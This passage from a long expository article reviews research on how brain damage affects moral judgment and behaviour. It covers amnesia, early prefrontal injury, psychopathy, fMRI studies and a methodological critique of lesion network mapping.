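McCormick and colleagues propose that a healthy person faced with the submarine dilemma recoils from shooting a man, then imagines the crew reaching the surface alive and weighs that against the horror. The hippocampus helps to build the imagined scene. Patients with hippocampal damage still recoil but can't picture the rescue well enough for it to affect their decision much, so they follow their first reaction. Patients with vmPFC damage may also imagine the scene poorly, but they react less strongly to the killing, so they decide mostly by the number of survivors.

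If this is right, the patients had the same aversion to killing as before, or a stronger one, and less to weigh against it. Their refusals therefore don't show that they had become more principled. People also use this kind of imagination to remember a holiday or plan a weekend, so it isn't specifically moral. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* applies a similar idea to much simpler choices between two familiar items.

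One weakness of this explanation is that poor imagination could just as easily have produced the opposite result, since people imagine victims as well as survivors. Gao and colleagues describe a hypothesis from the psychologist Joshua Greene's work on moral judgment that people who can vividly imagine themselves in a scenario are more likely to refuse to do harm, while those who feel removed from it are more likely to choose the option that saves more lives. On that view, amnesia should make people more utilitarian. McCormick and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the experiment with drawings of the scenes in view throughout. If patients then answered as healthy people do, that would be good evidence that they had refused because they couldn't picture the rescue.

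### Studies that disagree

K.C. gave the answers that Greene's hypothesis predicts. He was one of several people with amnesia studied in *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016). According to Gao and colleagues, he consistently chose the utilitarian option and explained each time that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. None of the other patients was as extreme, and one leaned towards refusing to do harm.

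K.C.'s brain damage may explain the difference. The accident had bruised his orbitofrontal cortex, mainly on the right, and Gao and colleagues think this could have caused his utilitarian answers, either alone or together with his amnesia. He had also lost far more of his hippocampus than McCormick and colleagues' patients, whose hippocampi were on average about 17 per cent smaller than the healthy men's on the left and 12 per cent smaller on the right. Those patients described events from their own lives with about two-thirds as much detail as healthy people, whereas K.C. could describe none. If poor imagination alone made people refuse the utilitarian option, he should have refused it more often than they did. Nobody gave him the dilemmas before his accident, so he may always have put the good of the many first.

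The wording of the questions was another possible reason for the conflict. Craver and colleagues asked whether an act was morally acceptable, while McCormick and colleagues asked "Would you…?", which may stir stronger feelings. Verfaellie, Hunsberger and Keane (2021) tested this explanation in *Episodic processes in moral decisions*. They asked people with amnesia from medial temporal lobe damage to judge whether harmful acts were acceptable, and worded the question either personally or abstractly. The wording made no difference to either the patients or the healthy people. The patients were less willing to accept the harmful acts in both versions, though the researchers had expected a difference only in the personal one, and they found the acts more emotionally intense. This supports McCormick and colleagues' main result but not their suggestion about why Craver and colleagues hadn't found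 it.

One of Verfaellie and colleagues' patients didn't follow the pattern, and that patient's damage extended into the amygdala on both sides. This single case can't settle whether the amygdala produces the aversion and whether losing it removes the refusals. *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage* (van Honk, Terburg and colleagues, 2022) describes five people with damage confined to one part of the amygdala on both sides, who refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. Refusal is therefore not specific to amnesia.

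These studies make it fairly likely that hippocampal damage often makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for many. More important for the question of values, none of them found that losing episodic memory makes people indifferent to harm. K.C. was willing to sacrifice someone each time, perhaps partly because of damage to his frontal lobe, but even he justified his answers by the good of other people.

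### Changing one's mind about people

People also use memory to decide whom to trust and whom to avoid. In *Detestable or marvelous?*, Croft, Duff and colleagues (2010) asked patients with damage to the hippocampus, the vmPFC or other parts of the brain to judge the moral character of strangers. The patients then learned about good, bad or neutral things each stranger had done, and judged the strangers again.

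Surprisingly, the people who had trouble forming new memories changed their opinions most, and the vmPFC patients changed theirs least. Croft and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC gives moral information its emotional weight, while the hippocampus supplies the context needed to judge it fairly. If a neighbour who has been helpful for ten years snaps at someone one morning, most people would put it down to a bad night, but a person who can't recall those ten years can judge the neighbour only by that morning.

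Everyone in the experiment was judging strangers, though, so it isn't clear exactly what context the hippocampal patients lacked. They may instead have reacted more strongly to what they learned, as McCormick and colleagues' patients seemed to do with the dilemmas. On either explanation, the patients still cared whether people behaved well but had trouble giving a single act the right amount of weight.

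### What relatives noticed

Relatives often notice changes that laboratory tests miss, so McCormick and colleagues asked a close relative of each of their five patients to rate his traits before the illness and at the time of the study. The relatives had known the patients for 32 years on average. Each rating could change by up to six points in either direction. The largest average increases were in being easily overwhelmed (2.4 points) and depending on others (2.0), followed by lack of stamina, lack of initiative and social withdrawal (1.8 each).

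The researchers compared these scores with published ones for seven vmPFC patients. Irritability had risen by 2.1 points in the vmPFC patients but only 0.2 in the hippocampal patients, and inappropriate emotion had risen by 2.3 points compared with 0.8. The two groups did not differ significantly on most of the other traits, including insensitivity and impulsiveness, which is a problem for the view that amnesia leaves character unchanged. But the groups were tiny, the two sets of relatives used different rating scales, and the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, a man who never starts anything may have lost interest or may have forgotten what he meant to do.

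The hippocampal patients could also describe how they had changed. Most said they had become more emotional or more nervous with other people, and their relatives' ratings matched. K.C., who learned very few new facts after his accident, did learn something about his own traits. Evidently, people can know what they are like without remembering anything they have done. Many vmPFC patients, by contrast, remember much of what they have done but have poor insight into how they have changed.

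### Caring about someone and knowing what to do

McCormick and colleagues' 2018 review mentions a woman with hippocampal amnesia who raised two children and kept a few close friends, with a lot of help from her husband and parents. She didn't need episodic memory to love her children, but a parent who can't remember what happened earlier in the day doesn't know whether a child has taken her medicine or that she came home from school in tears. In such cases, other people's help makes up for the missing information and doesn't need to supply concern for the child.

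Some evidence suggests that memory matters most for kindness to people one knows. The review also describes a patient with amnesia since early in life who could work out what strangers were experiencing but struggled to do so for familiar people. General knowledge is often enough to tell that a stranger who has lost a job will be upset, but it takes specific memories to know that a certain friend hated the job and will be relieved. This may partly explain why other researchers have found reduced empathy in people with hippocampal damage, even though such patients usually pass standard tests of understanding other minds.

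Promises are a harder case, because keeping one depends on remembering it. A man with severe amnesia may think that breaking a promise is wrong, feel ashamed when someone tells him he has broken one, and break another that afternoon. His friends would be right not to rely on him, but that wouldn't make him dishonest. Writing his promises down and checking the list might make him fairly reliable again, though it would do much less for someone who no longer cared about keeping promises.

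EVR scored normally on standard memory tests but became unreliable at work and at home. Patients like H.M. show the opposite pattern, and this double dissociation is good evidence that concern for others doesn't depend on recalling one's own life. Such concern may still depend on other kinds of memory. H.M. and K.C. both became amnesic as adults, and both still knew what words like "cruel" and "fair" meant. K.C. could play the piano without remembering a single lesson, and a person may likewise remain honest without remembering being taught to be. Values may be a kind of knowledge or habit that can last without the hippocampus. If so, damage to other kinds of memory could harm values more, as it seems to have done in Zahn and colleagues' patients, many of whom no longer fully understood the social concepts they needed to treat people well.

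## What happens when moral learning goes wrong in childhood?

EVR could say how people ought to behave because he had spent 35 years learning it before his brain surgery. A small child with similar damage has not had those years to learn. If people need the vmPFC only to act on what they know about right and wrong, the child should grow up like EVR, knowing how to behave but not reliably doing it. If people also need the vmPFC to learn what matters, the child's understanding should suffer too.

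### Two injuries in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and others at the University of Iowa described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. One was a 20-year-old woman. A vehicle had run her over at 15 months, and she seemed to recover fully within days. At three she hardly responded to punishment. Her teachers thought her intelligent, but by 14 she was so disruptive that she had to enter the first of several treatment centres. She lied constantly, stole from her family and other children, and was often in trouble with the police for shoplifting. She became pregnant at 18, and as a mother she was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs.

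The other was a man of 23. Surgeons had removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe when he was three months old. He had only mild problems in his first years at school, but they became much worse after he left high school, when nobody organised his days for him. He ran up large debts, committed clumsy thefts, sometimes assaulted people and neglected his child. Neither patient showed any guilt.

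Both patients had grown up in stable homes with attentive, college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally, so their upbringing probably wasn't to blame. Like EVR, they had normal intelligence and memory, but their conduct was worse. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood. Those people generally didn't steal or attack anyone, and their behavior mostly harmed themselves.

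The two patients also differed from the adult-onset patients in how they talked about morality. The researchers interviewed them using a dilemma based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, in which a man can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The interviewer asks whether he should steal it and why, then scores the reasons. People at the lowest level, which Kohlberg called preconventional, think mainly about what will happen to themselves, such as going to prison. People at higher levels appeal to other people's needs or to general principles. Both patients reasoned at the lowest level, which is typical of ten-year-olds. They also had few ideas about how to settle everyday disagreements.

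Anderson's team suggested that the two patients had never acquired the moral knowledge that adult-onset patients keep. That is plausible, but the interview measures how well people explain themselves, so someone who cares about others but can't say why will get a low score. The patients' problems also extended beyond morality. Both failed a planning puzzle and kept choosing the bad decks in the gambling task, and the man lived in filth and ate frozen food without cooking it.

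The team also compared these patients with children who lose the whole left cerebral cortex at a similar age. Those children's language problems seem to end up milder than these patients' social problems. Young brains can often work around an injury, but these patients' brains apparently couldn't.

### Age at injury

Two cases are too few to show that age made the difference. In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) therefore looked for the same contrast in a larger group. They tested eight people who had suffered vmPFC damage by age 16 and nine whose childhood damage was elsewhere in the brain, as Ulu (2014) explains in *Egocentric, Thief and/or Murderer*. They used Koenigs and colleagues' scenarios and compared the answers with those of that study's adult-onset patients and healthy people.

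The people with early vmPFC damage were more willing than any other group to break a moral rule for their own benefit. One of them thought it would be fine to lie on a CV or harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's account of the study, *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014). Those injured before the age of five approved of such acts most often, followed by those injured during their school years. Healthy people and people injured as adults rarely did.

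Only some of the early patients' answers were selfish. They approved about as often as everyone else of minor wrongs that help other people, such as lying to save someone from physical harm. Taber-Thomas and colleagues took this to mean that the patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. If so, they have the ordinary value in a weak form. This interpretation may be too generous, since the person telling the lie loses nothing by it, so even a very slight concern for others would be enough to approve of it.

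There were only eight patients, so each age band contained a handful of people at most, and the patients may have differed in the size of their injuries as well as in age. Bahia, Takada and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, describe another case that fits the pattern. When a Brazilian man was nine, an iron bar fractured his skull at a sawmill. He had been a polite boy and an excellent pupil, but he became disobedient and quarrelsome. As an adult he punched his teenage son in front of the boy's friends for little reason, and then had suicidal thoughts about it. He also felt guilty about attacking his own friends, but he avoided apologising because he feared that a rebuke would make him attack them again.

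This man had lost much of his restraint but clearly still minded hurting people. Bahia and colleagues point out that a nine-year-old has already learned most social rules. They add that the injury spared part of his prefrontal cortex, mainly on the left, which could equally explain why he still felt guilt.

### A boy with a malformed vmPFC

*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a 14-year-old, B.W., whose left vmPFC had developed abnormally before birth, so he can't have learned anything with a normal one. His parents noticed no serious misbehaviour until he was six, when he began to steal, lie and attack people. When they punished him, he would do the same thing again the next day.

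B.W. went into hospital at 11 after threatening suicide, and while there he bargained for a mobile phone, an electric scooter and his own bedroom. He later said that he had never intended to harm himself. Later, his father restrained him one night to stop him from hurting a sibling. The next day B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench. His father was most worried that he did it "in cold blood, without any emotion." Unlike Anderson's two patients, who were aggressive on impulse and made almost childlike attempts to cover up what they had done, B.W. could plan. His parents' answers to a screening questionnaire gave him a higher score for psychopathic traits than 99.8 per cent of children.

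B.W.'s parents were caring, and none of his five siblings behaved like this. Boes and colleagues also mention two adults who had suffered damage of similar size and location and had mild problems or none. This is good evidence that the timing matters, but other factors may have contributed. B.W. had had epilepsy since he was four, and his seizures became more frequent as his behaviour got worse. When surgeons later operated to stop the seizures, they also found abnormal cells in his left amygdala. The researchers doubt that the amygdala was the main cause, because such cells are common in people with this type of epilepsy, who very rarely behave as he did.

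In Kohlberg's interview, B.W. reasoned at the preconventional level, like Anderson's patients. On another test of moral understanding, he did as well as his siblings. He judged it worse to hurt people than to break a social convention, and he gave pain as a reason for not punching someone in the face. But his reason for not breaking a playground swing was that he might get detention. Whether B.W. counts as understanding morality therefore depends partly on the test. The test he passed has also been central to a long dispute about psychopathy.

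### Hitting people and talking in class

The test covers two kinds of wrongdoing. Moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, harm people or violate their rights. Conventional transgressions, such as talking in class, break a rule that keeps a group in order. Even children of about three and a quarter distinguish between the two. Blair, Marsh and colleagues describe how most people answer in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*.

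| Question | Talking in class | Hitting another child |
|---|---|---|
| How bad is it? | Usually less serious | Usually more serious |
| Would it be all right if there were no rule against it? | Usually yes | Usually no |
| Why is it wrong? | It breaks the rules | It hurts someone |

People can sort an act as a moral or conventional wrong without having heard of it before. In a 1985 experiment, the psychologist Judith Smetana described acts to children using nonsense words. The children treated "dool" as a moral transgression if X had done it and made Y cry, but as a breach of convention if X had done it and a teacher had told X off.

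The British psychologist James Blair proposed in 1995 that children learn this distinction from other people's distress. He thought a sad or frightened face automatically makes people freeze and pay attention, and that this feels unpleasant. A toddler who grabs a toy and sees the other child burst into tears has this reaction just after grabbing. After this happens enough times, merely thinking about grabbing becomes unpleasant too. On this account, children don't have to work out what anyone is thinking, which would explain why autistic children, who often find that difficult, still pass the test.

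Blair argued that people with psychopathy react too weakly to other people's distress for this learning to work. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Researchers usually measure it with psychologist Robert Hare's checklist, with a typical threshold of 30 points out of 40. In 1997 Blair and others showed pictures to 18 men with psychopathy, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. Sackris reports that the men's skin responded less than other prisoners' to crying faces, but about as much to threatening pictures, such as a shark's open mouth.

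The philosopher Shaun Nichols objected that an earthquake also makes people cry, and nobody thinks earthquakes are morally wrong. So learning to dislike whatever causes distress can only be part of learning what "wrong" means. Blair and colleagues later revised the theory, proposing that the amygdala links acts to the distress they cause, that the medial orbitofrontal cortex uses these links to make decisions, and that people learn about conventions mainly from anger. If Blair is right, Anderson's patients may have had a related problem, since neither learned much from punishment.

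### What offenders with psychopathy know

Blair tested his theory in 1995 by giving the moral/conventional task to ten psychopathic men in a secure hospital. Six of them failed to make the distinction in the usual way. Philosophers have often cited this as proof that people with psychopathy can't make real moral judgments. But Sackris points out that Blair had expected the men to treat moral transgressions as breaches of convention, and they instead treated breaches of convention as moral transgressions. The men may have condemned everything to improve their chances of release.

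Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that forced them to choose which acts were moral wrongs, so condemning everything no longer helped. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some narrower parts of the psychopathy measure were related to performance, but the study gives no support to the idea that psychopathy in general makes people unable to draw the distinction.

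In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser instead used dilemmas to compare 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups approved of impersonal harm, such as diverting the trolley with a lever, more often than of harming someone directly, and their judgments did not differ significantly. However, a stressful task raised cortisol, a stress hormone, in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopathic offenders. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make normal moral judgments without normal emotional reactions.

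The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopathic men approved 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the comparison groups did. Only three of the dilemmas about direct harm involved serving oneself, where a difference seems most likely. Taber-Thomas and colleagues reanalysed another team's data and found that psychopathic criminals approved of self-serving harm more often than other criminals did. The Dutch study also didn't measure whether the men cared about anyone, so the second half of its title is an inference from their flat stress response and what they had done.

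In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled many studies in a meta-analysis and found only a small link between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. A link this small is hard to detect in a group of 14, which may be one reason individual studies disagree. It also means that many people with psychopathy make moral judgments much as others do. In a 2020 review, Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues went further and concluded that people with clinical psychopathy appear to be as capable of moral judgment as anyone else.

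### Knowing and not caring

These results are evidence that people with psychopathy know which acts are wrong, but they don't settle whether such people fully understand why. The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern diagnosis, compared one of his patients to a colour-blind man. The patient could repeat the right words and say he understood, but he had no way of discovering that he didn't. A colour-blind driver can pass a test on traffic lights by remembering that red is at the top. Similarly, an offender may have learned that people count hitting as worse than talking in class without really understanding why.

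If this reply covered every correct answer a psychopathic person could give, no test could prove Cleckley wrong. But the comparison with colour blindness suggests a better test. The colour-blind driver would make mistakes if someone rearranged the lamps. Researchers could test moral understanding in a similar way by describing unfamiliar acts, as Smetana did with her nonsense words, and varying how subtly the acts hurt people. If offenders with psychopathy sorted these acts as accurately as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that they were only repeating what they had heard.

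There is also some evidence about what such offenders value, as distinct from what they know. In Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl's *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (2011), 222 male prisoners reported how strongly they supported moral concerns such as preventing harm, fairness and respect for authority. Those with more psychopathic traits tended to support core moral values less. Their self-reports are risky to rely on, because pathological lying is one of the items on Hare's checklist. But liars normally want to look better than they are, so an admission of caring less is more believable than a claim to care a lot.

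SPSP, an American society of personality and social psychologists, published an account of research in which young offenders with psychopathic traits had a broader range of unusual moral views than adults with such traits do. The account suggests that their moral reasoning may mature late, or that they may just learn to give acceptable answers. If their reasoning does mature, a person can acquire ordinary moral knowledge slowly and without relying much on sympathy, perhaps in the same way as they learn other facts about what people expect.

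Current evidence suggests that adults with psychopathy know right from wrong but care less about the difference than other people do. It doesn't show that they are completely indifferent.

### Problems outside morality

Sackris doubts that psychopathy could be a moral deficit of any kind. He argues that the brain uses the same feelings of liking and disliking for all sorts of choices, so someone with dulled emotions should also have trouble deciding what to eat or wear. This is a good objection to the idea that psychopathy disables a separate moral faculty. It is less effective against Blair, who proposed that psychopaths respond weakly to one kind of signal, other people's distress. Someone with that weakness might choose clothes sensibly and still treat people badly.

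But people with psychopathy do seem to have difficulties beyond responding to other people's distress. In 1957 the American psychologist David Lykken gave volunteers a maze of switches in which some wrong choices brought an electric shock. The psychopathic participants learned the right route about as well as the others, but they were worse at avoiding the switches that shocked them. Blair himself argues in *The emergence of psychopathy* (2006) that genetic differences make punishment less salient to people with psychopathy. A child who isn't much bothered by punishment will probably learn less from it about both other people's interests and his own.

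Attention may also be part of the problem. The psychologist Joseph Newman and his colleagues reported in 2010 that psychopathic prisoners had an unusually weak startle response to a threat when the task directed their attention to something else, but a roughly normal response when the task required them to attend to the threat. If the same is true of other people's distress, a mugger might be capable of reacting to his victim's fear but not notice it while he is looking for a wallet.

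### Inconsistent brain scans

If psychopathy came from a fault in one part of the brain, scans might show whether that part handled only moral concerns. In *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, Johanson, Vaurio and colleagues (2020) reviewed 118 studies that looked for such faults using magnetic resonance imaging. Many found differences, but in many areas, including the frontal and temporal lobes, the amygdala, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. Some results contradicted each other. Several studies found a smaller amygdala in people with psychopathy, but one found a larger one. The nucleus accumbens, a structure involved in reward, was 13 per cent smaller in one study, but others found it was larger in people with more psychopathic traits.

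Johanson and colleagues still think that psychopathy involves abnormalities in the brain's emotional systems and in the uncinate fasciculus, the tract that connects the anterior temporal lobe to the vmPFC. Other researchers are more sceptical. Sackris compares two meta-analyses of brain activity that shared 16 publications. The 2019 meta-analysis found reduced activity in the amygdala, but the 2022 one didn't. Another meta-analysis found less grey matter in two prefrontal regions, but every study in it had used participants with a history of substance abuse, which could explain some of the difference.

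Selective reporting makes these contradictions harder to interpret. Jarkko Jalava and colleagues argued in 2021 that researchers in this field tend to play down null results, or comparisons that showed no difference. If a team examines ten regions and emphasises the two that differ, readers will think the brain is damaged when most of it looked normal. Jalava and others also suspect that the checklist groups together people who have little in common except having behaved badly. Daniel Tranel, the senior researcher on Taber-Thomas's study, says that the brain of a typical person with psychopathy looks entirely normal on an ordinary scan. So although early vmPFC damage can produce something like psychopathy, most people with psychopathy don't have such damage.

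### Losing values and never learning them

People may need the vmPFC to develop moral understanding but need it much less to keep it, as Roskies suggested, and the same may be true of the amygdala. Speech depends on hearing in a similar way. A woman who goes deaf at 40 can go on speaking, but a child born deaf finds it much harder to learn to speak. Sackris mentions a man who fell ill as an adult and lost most of his limbic system, which includes the amygdala, but whose ideas about morality were unaffected.

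Early damage also has more time to cause further problems. Boes and colleagues suggest that distant parts of the brain need signals from the vmPFC to develop normally. The damage also changes a child's social life. The girl in Anderson's study had no friends, so she missed the quarrels and reconciliations through which other children learn what hurts people and how to make amends. By the time she was 20, it was impossible to separate the direct effects of her injury from the effects of this missed learning.

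An injury in adulthood can therefore weaken someone's concern for others without erasing decades of moral knowledge, but a person who grows up without that concern probably won't gain the same knowledge. Still, it isn't clear that any of these children grew up with no moral values at all. B.W. knew that pain was a reason not to punch someone, and Taber-Thomas's patients approved of lying to protect people. Anderson's team thought that other parts of the brain might take over moral learning if teachers used a different balance of reward and punishment, perhaps with the help of drugs. Their two patients' treatment programmes had all failed, but none had been designed for this kind of injury.

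## Is there a moral region or network in the brain?

So much of the evidence about moral behaviour comes from patients with vmPFC damage that the region can seem to be the brain's moral centre. Researchers can use brain imaging to check this in two ways. They can scan healthy people making judgements about right and wrong to see which parts of the brain become more active. They can also compare scans of people who turned to crime after a brain injury to see what the damaged areas have in common.

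### What a scan of a moral judgment can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects the extra oxygen that blood carries to more active parts of the brain. The whole brain is always active, so one scan of someone condemning a theft reveals very little. Researchers therefore scan volunteers during a moral task and a comparison task, then look for places where the signal was stronger during the moral one.

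Findings about a moral region or network depend heavily on which stories are compared. Volunteers might read about a woman who steals from her sister, and then about a choice between a train and a bus. Only the first story has a victim, a motive to work out and a family quarrel to imagine, and any of these could explain the difference between the scans.

Even with a better comparison, activity during moral judgment wouldn't show that a region is specific to morality. Suppose a region becomes more active in 8 out of 10 moral tasks and in 6 out of 10 other tasks about people. If a volunteer is equally likely to be doing either kind of task, activity in that region raises the probability of a moral task from 50 per cent to only 57 per cent (8 ÷ 14). The right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, is a real example. It often becomes active when people make moral judgments,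 but *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* notes that it is also involved in working out what others are thinking, redirecting attention and perceiving how living things move.

A brain region can also be active during a moral judgment without being needed for it. For example, a story about cruelty may upset a reader and activate regions involved in emotion, even if the reader would have condemned the cruelty just as firmly without being upset.

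### "Everywhere and maybe nowhere"

In the best-known early study, published in 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned nine people in each of two experiments as they answered 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. "Personal" moral dilemmas, such as the one about pushing a bystander, produced more activity than the others in areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, including part of the middle of the frontal lobes. These dilemmas produced less activity in areas linked to holding information in mind. Greene's team concluded that emotion plays a larger part in some moral judgments than in others.

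They also found that "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as the one with the lever, produced brain activity more like that of non-moral dilemmas than that of personal ones. If one region handled all moral questions, both kinds of moral dilemma should have activated it. According to *Neural correlates of decision making related to information security*, Greene later thought that moral reasoning comes from many regions working together, none of which is devoted to it.

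Liane Young and James Dungan reached a similar conclusion in their 2012 review, *Where in the brain is morality? Everywhere and maybe nowhere*. Morality is "everywhere" because people judge right and wrong using emotion, reasoning and an understanding of other minds, which together involve much of the brain, and "maybe nowhere" because nobody had found a brain system that serves morality alone. *The default mode network and social understanding of others* describes how researchers then turned from looking for a moral region to asking which general abilities contribute to moral judgment. It also notes that the areas active in moral tasks are closely associated with the default mode network, a group of regions that are active together when people rest and their minds wander.

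Brain injuries and ordinary fMRI scans are both too coarse to reveal whether a general region contains a small group of cells specific to morality. Even the smallest unit in a scan contains a huge number of neurons.

### Different kinds of wrong

Later researchers looked for differences within morality. Frederic Hopp and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of bad behaviour. Some described moral violations of several kinds, such as cruelty, cheating and disloyalty, and others described odd behaviour that only broke a social convention. The moral violations had a shared effect, producing more activity than the breaches of convention did in areas that people use to understand other minds. But each kind of violation also produced its own detailed pattern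 of activity across the cortex, and these responses varied with people's political views.

Separate patterns of brain activity don't require separate moral mechanisms. A story about a soldier who changes sides and one about a man who cheats at cards also differ in their settings, their characters and the feelings they arouse, and these differences could produce separate patterns. The same kind of analysis could probably distinguish recipes from weather forecasts, but that wouldn't show that the brain has a part dedicated to recipes.

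In *Modular morals*, Wilkinson, Curry and colleagues (2024) asked whether people's values are visible in the structure of their brains. They used a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating: family values, group loyalty, reciprocity, heroism, deference, fairness and respect for property. When they pooled earlier imaging studies, they found evidence for a mixture of general and specific mechanisms. They then compared 607 people's questionnaire answers about these values with their brain scans. In a search of the whole brain, they found no reliable link between any of the values and the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains nerve cell bodies.

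This counts against the idea that someone who cares a lot about loyalty has an enlarged loyalty region. It is only weak evidence against smaller effects, since Scott Marek and others argued in 2022 that studies linking brain differences to behaviour need thousands of people to give reliable results. Volume is also a crude measure, because two people with the same amount of tissue could have learned very different things with it.

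### Seventeen people who turned to crime

If no single region is responsible for morality, a network might be. Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018), in *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, looked for one by studying people who committed crimes after brain damage. They were trying to explain why the damage turns up in such different places. Phineas Gage's was in the frontal lobes, while Charles Whitman, who killed 16 people in 1966, had a tumour that they place in the right temporal lobe. (Whitman is a doubtful example, because most experts involved in the case stressed that nobody could establish a connection between the tumour and the killings, according to *Forensic neuropathology*.)

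The researchers found 17 published cases with a clear link in time between the damage and the crimes. Fifteen reports stated that the person had committed no crimes before the damage, and in the other two cases the criminal behaviour stopped after treatment. Twelve of the 17 people had committed violent crimes, including assault, rape and murder. Nine had damage in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal area, three in or near the amygdala and three in the outer part of the anterior temporal lobe. The last two had damage higher in the frontal lobe and in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward. At least seven lesions did not reach the vmPFC or orbitofrontal cortex.

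Although no region was damaged in every patient, Darby and colleagues reported that all 17 damaged locations connect to the same network. They used lesion network mapping, a method for finding the brain regions normally connected to the locations damaged in patients who share a symptom. Two regions count as connected if their activity rises and falls together in healthy people at rest, whether or not nerve fibres join them directly. All 17 locations were connected to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior temporal lobes, and 16 to the vmPFC. Activity at all 17 also tended to fall when activity in part of the parietal lobe rose.

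The researchers then compared this network with areas active during various tasks. The lesion sites were connected to areas involved in making moral decisions, judging what things are worth and understanding other minds, but not to those involved in empathy or controlling one's own thinking. Activity at the lesion sites tended to rise and fall with activity in areas involved in refusing to harm someone directly, and to move in the opposite direction from activity in areas involved in utilitarian decisions. These patterns were much weaker or absent for 63 lesions that had caused four other neurological syndromes. A second set of 23 cases, in which it was less clear whether the damage preceded the crimes, gave nearly the same network. Twenty of these were prisoners whose lesions doctors had found by chance.

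If this is right, damage in many places could disturb the same network and lead to crime. But the network would not be purely moral, since people also use much of it to decide what to buy or to guess what a friend is thinking. Darby and colleagues also point out that they did not measure the patients' brain activity or test their behaviour, so it is unknown whether the distant regions were working badly or even whether the patients made abnormal moral decisions.

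### How lesion network mapping works

The method has three steps.

1. Researchers trace each patient's damage onto a standard picture of the brain.
2. They use scans of healthy people, 1,000 of them in Darby and colleagues' study, to find how strongly activity in the damaged place goes with activity everywhere else. This gives one connection map per patient.
3. They combine the patients' maps, for example by averaging them or by counting how many patients have a connection to each place.

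The patients contribute only the locations of their lesions. All the information about connections comes from the healthy people, and it is the same for every study that uses those scans. van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that researchers can therefore replace the second step with one large table, which lists the average connection between every pair of regions. Each patient's map is just the row of the table for the damaged region, and the final map is an average of rows:

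value of the map at region R = average, over all patients, of the connection between R and the damaged region

Suppose a brain has only three regions, with these invented connections:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Region B is a hub with strong connections to both other regions. A patient with damage at A gets the map 1.0, 0.8, 0.1, and a patient with damage at C gets 0.1, 0.6, 1.0. The following table gives the average maps for several groups of patients.

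| Patients | Lesions at A, B, C | Map at A | Map at B | Map at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each region | 1, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Ten who began to steal | 5, 2, 3 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Ten with migraine | 3, 2, 5 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Ten who began to stutter | 5, 0, 5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Ten with damage only at A | 10, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Stealing, migraine and stuttering all seem to involve B most, although nobody in the stuttering group has damage there. B ranks first because it has the largest total in the connection table, and scattered lesions sample the whole table. As the lesions become more evenly spread, the map for every symptom approaches the first row.

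Counting connections instead of averaging them doesn't remove the problem. If researchers count any value above 0.5 as a connection, B is connected to all three regions, so 100 per cent of patients will have a lesion connected to B, whatever their symptom.

In the last group, all the lesions are in one place, so the map is the row for that place. It doesn't drift towards the hub, but it contains no information about the symptom beyond the location of the damage.

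### The same map for psychosis and migraine

According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Martijn van den Heuvel noticed the problem in December 2024 while applying the method to psychosis. He saw that the published psychosis network resembled those for addiction and depression. As he read further, he kept finding the same regions, even for migraine and vertigo.

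His team then analysed 102 published maps from 72 studies. Maps for addiction, migraine, stuttering and a disturbed sense of controlling one's own actions correlated with one another at between 0.62 and 0.89, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Some maps hardly changed when the researchers moved the lesions to random places. Maps made from as few as ten scattered lesions resembled the totals of the connection table (a correlation above 0.44), and the correlation rose above 0.62 with 20 to 25 lesions, a typical number for such studies. Nine basic features of the table accounted for 93 per cent of the variation, on average, in the maps with available lesion data.

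The three-region example therefore describes a real weakness in the method, but the maps are not all the same. Across the 102 maps, the correlation between pairs had an average strength of 0.40, so many pairs differed a good deal.

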